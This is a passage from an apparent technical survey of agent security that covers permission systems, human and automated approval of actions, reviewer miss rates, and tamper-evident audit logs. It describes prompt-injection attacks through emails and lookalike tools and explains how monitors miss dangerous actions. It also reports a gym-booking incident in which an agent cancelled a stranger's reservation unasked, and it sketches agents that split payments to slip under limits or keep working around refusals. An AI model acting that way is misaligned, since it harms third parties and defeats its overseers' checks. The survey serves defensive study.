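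FIDES could catch the false invoice, because it labels the account number in the email as untrusted, and a policy could require the number to come from a trusted source, such as the supplier records. However, the amount also comes from the email, and a policy that required trusted amounts would stop the company from paying any invoice that arrived by email. The company could accept untrusted amounts below $5,000, but an inflated bill under that limit could then get through. It would also have to decide in advance which sources to trust, and if an employee had already copied the false account number into the supplier records, FIDES would label it as trusted.

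CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the two roles more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model extracts values from emails or web pages. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those tags before every tool call. Hostile text can change a value but cannot add a step to the plan. In the invoice task, the remaining danger is a changed value, so the company would still need a rule about where account numbers may come from.

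This separation has practical drawbacks. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent and makes it less useful, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. A program is also easy to write in advance for a task like "pay these three invoices," but not for "do whatever the email asks," because the steps depend on the email.

### AC4A: one permission for programs and web pages

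All these designs check calls to named tools. Some agents work through a browser, reading pages and clicking buttons, and a rule about the arguments of "pay_supplier" has no effect on a click. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource an agent tries to reach, so the same permission applies to both tool calls and browser actions. For example, "Read June 2026" covers that month in a calendar whether the agent requests it through a programming interface or opens the calendar's web page.

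Each application supplies a function that works out which resources a call would touch. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted everything it needs. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers any part the agent may not use.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works on real sites, but gives no attack success rate to compare with Progent's or FIDES's.

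AC4A cannot yet express the full payment rule, because it has no direct way to limit amounts and its permissions last until someone removes them. It also relies on the application to report correctly what each call accesses. Any part of a web page that the configuration file does not cover stays visible and usable, so a redesign could expose a button that the file used to cover. Progent's default is safer here because it blocks whatever its rules do not cover.

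### Broad rules and misleading descriptions

Over-broad permissions are common outside research prototypes. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically set up an agent with every tool its role might ever need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages people install to teach an agent a particular job, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (nearly one in ten) could take actions beyond what the user's task required. Restricting those actions prevented 88.56% of the cases the researchers could trigger.

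A narrow rule can still fail if it relies on a false description. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB occurred because an attacker's tool had a name and description that closely resembled those of a legitimate tool. The model that drafted the rules allowed the attacker's tool, and the enforcement point applied the rules as written. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, the attack rate fell to zero. MiniScope's guarantees likewise don't cover a service whose methods behave differently from their documentation. A deployer therefore needs to review tools before the agent can use them, and again when they change.

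### A gym that did not check who was cancelling

*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, August 2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, an Australian man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular class. The agent booked places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled another member's reservation, then told him that the system did not check whether people were cancelling their own bookings. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it could not restore the member's place.

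The agent overreached, since Andrew had asked a question, not told it to remove anyone. But the gym's software also lacked an enforcement point of its own, so the system behind the website accepted requests that broke the limits the website showed to members. A member who used only the website would probably never have discovered this, but an agent that can write its own requests may find such a gap while looking for a way to finish its task.

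A rule on Andrew's side could have allowed cancellations only for his own membership number, but someone would have had to think of it, and the agent's requests would have had to pass through the software that applied it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent's proxy cannot cover an agent's built-in tools when they bypass it. A check at the service applies to every caller, including agents whose owners set no rules. The gym needed to check that the person making the request was the person who held the booking, which is standard in ordinary software.

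It is also unclear who is responsible in this case. IBTimes UK lists three Australian computer offences that cover such conduct. All three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. The outlet found no reports of charges.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Even when every service checks every request, a series of permitted actions can produce a result that the company meant to forbid. Suppose a genuine supplier sends a bill for $19,200, and a rule blocks any payment over $5,000. The agent, looking for another way to finish the task, makes four payments of $4,800 to the same approved account, and each one passes. To prevent this, the enforcement point must keep a running total for each supplier where the model cannot change it. If several agents can pay, they must share one total. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the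 main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

Confidential data can leak in a similar way. An agent may have permission to read the customer list and to send email, even though the company would never allow it to email that list to an outsider. Noyan proposes rules that prohibit particular combinations of permissions. FIDES handles this case more flexibly, because the label on the customer list follows the data into the email, and the policy engine can block the email based on its recipient. But its labels do not track the total of an agent's payments, so a company would need both kinds of control.

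The steps may also belong to different agents. One agent might update supplier records from incoming email, while another pays only the accounts in those records. Each permission is sensible for its agent's job, but together they would let the fraudster change the stored account by email and then receive the payment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across all of an organisation's agents before they run. The company could then withdraw one of the two permissions or require a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details.

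## When a person must approve an action, and how well approval works

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found human approval during a task in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. It is easy to require a person's approval for every change to a supplier's bank details, but harder to decide which other actions need it, because each addition brings more prompts and so more approval fatigue.

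### Choosing the actions that need approval

Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, since people can correct other mistakes afterwards. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to repair. People chose which cases to report, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage. They propose that software let agents change files freely when it can reverse the changes, and ask the user first when it cannot. For example, software can restore an overwritten document from a saved copy, but it cannot make a leaked password secret again.

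Value is the simplest criterion to apply because a company can require approval for payments above $5,000 without asking a model to interpret anything. Such a limit misses small payments to the wrong person, so the recipient matters too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checking where program code will go before the agent uploads it. An upload that would be routine to a company's private store can be a leak if it goes to a public one.

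Some data is sensitive enough that even reading it may need approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

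Whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs approval depends on where it acts rather than on a list of risky actions. It can act freely inside a sandbox, which is a restricted environment, but must request approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. But a sandbox does not protect the files the agent needs for its work, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting those as well.

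The software has to recognise which actions meet the criteria for approval. Yan used a model's classification of tools to simulate a ban on each kind of action, such as spending or deleting. The simulated bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

For the company in the invoice example, the criteria might work out like this:

| Action | Approval needed? | Reason |
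|---|---|---|
| Read the day's invoices | No | It changes nothing, and the data stays in the company |
| Pay $4,800 to the account on file | No | The recipient is known and the amount is under the limit |
| Pay $4,800 to the account in the email | Yes | The recipient is new, and a transfer is hard to reverse |
| Change a supplier's stored bank details | Yes | Later payments will rely on the change |
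| Send a confirmation to an unfamiliar address | Yes | Nobody can recall the information once it is sent |

Changing the stored bank details is easy to undo, so a rule based only on reversibility would allow it without approval. The harm comes from later payments, which may go out before anyone notices the change.

### A single step or a whole plan

Claude Code can ask its user to approve a plan for a task as well as individual actions. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But the two rates measure different judgements. A prompt is about whether a command may run, while a plan is about how to do the work, so a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. Still, users usually see a plan while the task is fresh in their mind, and they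 make one decision instead of dozens.

Plan approval is limited because the employee approves the plan before the agent has seen the details. Until the agent opens the mailbox, its plan for the invoices can be little more specific than "pay each invoice from a known supplier". An employee who approves that plan has not approved a payment to the fraudster's account, because the account number appears only later. To block that payment, the plan would need a condition that an enforcement point can apply to each call, such as paying only the accounts on file.

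People may also prefer to check work partway through, when they can catch an early mistake before it spoils the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

Reviewing an agent's work at the end is more attractive if nothing has taken effect yet. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. A company could similarly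 queue the day's transfers and have someone review them before any reach the bank.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. After a person refuses a request, agents usually look for another way to finish the task, which is helpful if the person objected only to the method. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex. It then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend separate choices for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For instance, if an employee refuses to pay the account in the email, the agent should not then offer to save that account in the supplier records.

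### Binding an approval to the exact action

Under the test in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition because the agent may control that channel. An approval for a tool or a session fails the second because it does not specify the details of the call.

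In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, a gateway on a separate machine receives the agent's tool call and writes a standard description of it, d, with every argument included. The gateway then computes a digest, h(d), a short code that in practice changes if any part of the description changes. The user reads the description on a phone, and the phone signs the digest. The gateway will carry out an action d′ under that approval only if

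h(d′) = h(d)

and only if the approval has not expired and nobody has used it before. European payment rules contain a similar idea, since they tie a payer's authentication to the amount and the payee.

The gateway must also write the description that the person sees, because the agent's own account of the action may leave something out. Kodathala and colleagues allow the agent to add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. They tested the effect of the display on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described the action and 98% when the gateway did. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the size of the effect on human approvers is unknown.

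In many products, an agent's action can change after a person approves it. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for this in eight of the software packages that developers use to run agents, and found that it was possible in four.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that work in a browser, where a web page may change between the click and the submission. The software records the recipient and the amount when the person approves, then compares them with the request the browser is about to send. If either differs, the software cancels the action and asks for approval again.

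For the $4,800 payment, an approval screen might contain the following:

| What the approver sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's name and the amount | The tool call |
| The account that will receive the money | The tool call |
| The account that received the last payment | The company's payment records |
| The email in which the new account number appeared | The record of what the agent has read |
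| One payment only, within ten minutes | The approval rule |
| The agent's explanation, marked as the agent's | The model |

If the agent changes the account or the amount after approval, the digests no longer match and the gateway rejects the payment. But binding cannot correct a bad decision, so if the approver approves the payment without noticing that the two account numbers differ, the gateway will still pay the fraudster.

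### How well people catch dangerous commands

The 97% approval rate is up from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample from March 2026. To measure attention, researchers need to include a request that people should refuse.

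Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Anthropic compared their answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which an automated reviewer takes the person's place.

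| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of disagreement, and the other counts here are calculated from those. People caught 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer caught 89.0%. Of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, people blocked 6, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. That calculation assumes that people also have to answer all the routine prompts, and someone who saw only the hard cases might do better.

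Approval fatigue explains part of the result. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. But the testers approved most dangerous commands even at the start, so reducing the number of prompts would not have been enough to make their review reliable.

The study has important limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no work of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and its danger was clear, so the study provides little evidence about subtler cases. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands either side blocked in the same sessions.

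In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier tasks.

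Many users also seem to avoid the decision altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script names the script but not the files it will change.

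Practitioners recognise this habit in themselves, and it resembles the way clinicians learn to dismiss medication alerts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully and 33.6% said that they had become less careful over time. Interviewees also blamed deadlines. The researchers warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because a long series of approvals may reflect fatigue or hurry. Respondents reported more care when the stakes were obvious, with 76.6% saying that they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. For unexpected requests, the figure was 63.6%. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers suggest that people may overstate how careful they are.

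### Approving overreach in everyday tasks

Yan's study, from August 2026, is about people who do not work in software. Its 113 participants each supervised a simulated day of email, travel and errands in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

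| Design | How it worked | Participants | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The participant decided on all 18 actions | 34 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | A model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant | 44 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 35 | 39.6% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

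The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked no useful action that day, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too. This was reasonable, because they did not know in advance which actions the rule would cover. Participants were asked 56 times to approve an action that they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take. They approved it 24 times.

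People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who decided on every action. Yan could not establish why. The two groups saw different prompts, because a "never" rule removed some actions before anyone was asked. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they stopped.

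The way Yan recruited participants adds some doubt, because the late recruits could have differed from the rest. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules, to bring that group closer to the size of the others. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the late recruits did not create it. But that check includes only 16 people with standing rules.

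Yan's 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% come from different tasks, so they don't show that people without software backgrounds are better approvers than professional testers. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of 18 familiar actions, 7 of which were overreach, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a long series of technical prompts. The right answer was also less obvious in Yan's study, where most people approved the unrequested call to the airport, which could do little harm.

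The automated reviewers also had different jobs. Anthropic's reviewer blocked commands itself. Yan's model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so every one that went ahead in that group had a person's approval. That group's 53.9% therefore measures the participants' judgement and does not measure how well an automated reviewer performs when it makes the final decision.

### Showing what an action will bring about

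People might refuse more harmful requests if the approval prompt gave them better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the invoice example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

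The Cumulative Consent Ledger design repeats the user's original restriction and shows the exact action awaiting approval. Above the buttons, it shows the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, which in this case is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records that support this. The ledger does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction.

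In the study, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
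| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further benefit of moving from the log to the ledger is less certain, because only 20 people used each interface. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so rearranging the facts may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the ledger and log groups each approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

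Better prompts also take longer to answer. At 33 seconds each, fifty requests a day would take someone nearly half an hour, so a company could realistically require this kind of review only for a short list of actions. The volunteers were also probably more alert than an employee who sees one false invoice a year, because they knew they were there to judge requests and half of the requests were unsafe.

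The people in this study saw only correct statements of consequences. In practice, software has to work out those consequences, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately. The monitor records which files the agent made from which sources, without relying on the agent's own account. Given 120 violations, it raised an alert for 107, missed 7 and reported too little evidence for the other 6. When the monitor could block actions, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents used small, older models, but the monitor does not depend on a model's judgement.

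The monitor depends on complete records. When some were missing, it detected 51 of 80 violations that involved earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had them all. Blocking every uncertain case then reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. A confident but false statement could also mislead an approver, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice one.

For the false invoice, a useful statement would be: "This account number appears only in today's email. The last payment to this supplier went to a different account." Software can produce both sentences by comparing records.

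### Automated reviewers

Claude Code runs routine actions, such as reading files, without review and sends riskier ones to an automated reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could influence the reviewer's decision, and the results of tool calls because they may contain hostile text.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning rechecks whatever the quick one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the slower check reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let more overreach through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. After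 three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

Trębacz and colleagues estimate that this arrangement makes Codex stop for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Fewer prompts may also improve safety, because users who tire of prompts often switch them off, and then nobody reviews anything.

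How much a reviewer misses depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, run in April on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the 1,053 sessions (Anthropic) | 11.0% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety firm, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | 7% |
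| 52 real cases of overreach, with an earlier reviewer (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Synthetic cases of overreach in Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks in Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |

The 81.0% includes actions that Claude Code never sent to the reviewer. Of the actions it judged, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. But unclear instructions, such as asking an agent to "deal with the day's invoices", are common in ordinary work.

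Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. In auto mode, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models at the time. This is stronger evidence that the models resist attacks than that the reviewer stops them, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models without the reviewer.

A more basic difficulty is that a command's text may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes temporary files before rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, with different settings, it deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

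Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what happened. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the software restores the earlier state. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. In a second set, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the command used, and the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but the researchers ran it with a different reviewing model, so its score does not measure Anthropic's product. Caper cuts off the network during the trial run, and it works only for effects that software can undo, which excludes actions such as bank transfers.

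Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable. Requests are often imprecise, and even a better model could not supply some of the missing information, such as how much risk the user will accept, because only the user knows it. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the reviewer, and that users cannot judge how far to trust a check they cannot see. Their evidence from industry is already out of date. In April 2026 they found no production system that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and in October Anthropic announced it as the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams.

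The point about missing information still holds, but it is a reason to ask people a few questions that only they can answer. It is not a reason to have them approve every command, a task Anthropic's testers failed most of the time. The objection about opacity is harder to answer, because a user who never sees the approved actions cannot tell whether the reviewer has understood the limits of the task, and may learn of a mistake only from the damage.

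Neither company presents its reviewer as infallible. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to provide certainty, and warn that a reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Such a reviewer is poorly suited to judging the false invoice. If it sees only the employee's request and the payment call, it cannot tell whether the account number came from the supplier records or from a stranger's email. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to keep hostile text away from the reviewer. The fixed rule on supplier accounts always catches the difference. If the rule refers such payments to a person, that person might see a few requests a month instead of dozens a day. Since people often approve dangerous requests even when they are not tired, the company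 should also require a specific check before approval, such as calling the supplier on a number from the company's own records.

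## What must be logged and how a log can be trusted

Suppose the approver skips the phone call and approves the false invoice. The payment goes out that afternoon, and three weeks later the real supplier asks for its money. To find out what went wrong, the company depends on what its software recorded at the time. It may also have to convince the bank, an insurer or a court that nobody has altered those records since.

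### The fields of a record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record of each action, with eight fields that cover most of these questions. The record below adds links to other records and the employee's request, which Surapani and colleagues also want in the log.

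| Field | Entry for the false invoice | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Deal with the day's invoices", from the employee at 13:58 | What did a person ask for? |
| Chain of authority | Employee, then main agent (payments up to $5,000), then sub-agent (one payment of $4,800) | Whose authority did the payment use? |
| Software | Versions of the model, the agent's program and the payment tool | What was running? |
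| Proposed call | "pay_supplier", $4,800, account ending 7730, at 14:12:07 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Influencing content | Amount and account number from today's email; account on file ends 2216 | Where did each value come from? |
| Rule applied | Supplier account rule, version 12: account not on the list, so ask a person | What did the company's rules require? |
| Approval | Finance manager, 14:15:40, for this payment only, with a copy of the screen | Who allowed it, and what did they see? |
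| Call that ran | "pay_supplier", $4,800, account ending 7730, at 14:15:42 | Did the payment match the approval? |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number | What changed? |
| Links | Shared trace identifier, parent record, fingerprint of the previous record | What else belongs to this event, and has anyone altered it? |

The record separates the proposed call from the call that ran because software can change a call after approval. It includes the version of the rule because the company may have rewritten the rule by the time anyone investigates. It also includes a copy of the screen. If the approval field contained only "approved", the company could not tell whether the manager overlooked the mismatched account numbers or was never shown them.

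A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues give three possible results for checking a log against a rule: complied, violated or undecidable. The result is undecidable if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, however many events the log holds. For example, if a company requires approvers to see the account it last paid but doesn't log the approval screen, it cannot check whether they saw it.

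The log must also record refused attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the check.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes logging a record each time an agent's working information moves, such as when the agent delegates a task or when compaction shortens its conversation. Each record would include the rules in force, so an auditor could see if compaction had dropped one, as Yue believes happened to her instruction. At 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte, not counting stored emails and documents.

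### Joining records from several agents and services

No single program sees everything in the table. The mail server, both agents, the enforcement point and the bank each keep their own log. An ordinary application log works well when a person signs in to one program, because a session number connects each action to that person. It works less well here, for several reasons:

- The mail server identifies the email by a message number, the agent's software uses a conversation number, and the bank uses a payment reference.
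- If the bank's clock runs two minutes slow, the payment appears to have arrived before the manager approved it.
- One log may write the amount as 4800.00 and another as 480000 cents.
- If the main agent gave the sub-agent only a summary of the task, the employee's request is missing from every later record.

Surapani and colleagues call the result an attribution gap. They consider a valid call that nobody can trace to a person's task more dangerous than a call without credentials, because the valid call looks legitimate.

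Unstructured text is also hard to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and looked for the policy check on the harmful action. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. The researchers chose the queries themselves and compared their system with plain logs, so an established audit product might do better than the text search.

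A shared trace identifier solves part of the problem. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a short line of text that each service attaches to its requests:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The opening "00" is the format version. The long code identifies the whole task and stays the same from service to service. The shorter code identifies the request that led to this one, and each service that records its own step replaces it before calling the next. The final digits indicate whether the caller may have recorded the request. An investigator can collect every record with the same long code and use the shorter codes to work out which call led to which, even if the services' clocks are out of sync.

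The identifier helps only if every service passes it on and keeps its records. Many tracing tools save only a sample of requests to reduce cost, and W3C warns that this results in broken traces. Sampling is acceptable for finding slow software, but a company needs a record of every payment. The identifier also contains no signature, so it cannot prove who wrote the records it connects.

To show how the records relate, an investigator can build a provenance graph, a map of where things came from and who was responsible. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as an email or an account number. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a payment. An agent, in a broader sense than in the rest of this reference, is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. For the false invoice,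 part of the graph would be:

```
account number     wasDerivedFrom      fraudster's email
payment            used                account number
payment            wasAssociatedWith   payment sub-agent
payment sub-agent  actedOnBehalfOf     main agent
main agent         actedOnBehalfOf     employee
bank reference     wasGeneratedBy      payment
```

An investigator can start from the payment and follow the "actedOnBehalfOf" links to the employee and the other links to the fraudster's email. The investigator can also start from the email and find every other payment that used it.

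The vocabulary distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. In W3C's example, a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas has used the paint, but the picture is not derived from it. Software can often establish derivation for an exact value. For example, if the account number matches the email and not the supplier records, it came from the email. It is much harder to establish which of forty emails led the model to pay this invoice first. The graph may show everything the model read without showing what affected its decision.

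Full graphs also become large and slow to search. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping complete provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, still lists a shared record format as an open problem.

### A hash chain, step by step

A complete log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, to compute a fingerprint of each entry, which is a short code like the digest that binds an approval to an action. In practice nobody can find another text with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint covers both its own record and the fingerprint before it:

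h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)

The symbol || means joining the two pieces of text, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the payment has five records, and someone later changes record 3 from "rule required approval" to "rule allowed payment". A checker recomputes the chain from the start and compares the resulting fingerprints with the stored ones. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

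| Record | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the email | 8c1e | 8c1e | Yes |
| 2. Agent proposes the payment | 27b0 | 27b0 | Yes |
| 3. Enforcement point applies the rule | e95d | 41fa | No |
| 4. Manager approves | 0b73 | c6d8 | No |
| 5. Bank accepts the payment | 9a2f | 5e17 | No |

Records 4 and 5 have not changed, but their fingerprints no longer match the stored ones because they depend on the fingerprint for record 3. The first mismatch shows where the change was made. If the forger replaces only the third stored fingerprint with 41fa, record 3 matches and the first mismatch is at record 4.

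But because anyone can compute H, a forger who can write to the whole log can recompute the last three fingerprints as 41fa, c6d8 and 5e17, and the altered log then passes every check. The forgery is detectable only if someone else kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 9a2f. To match that copy, the forger would have to find a false history that also ends in 9a2f, which is not feasible.

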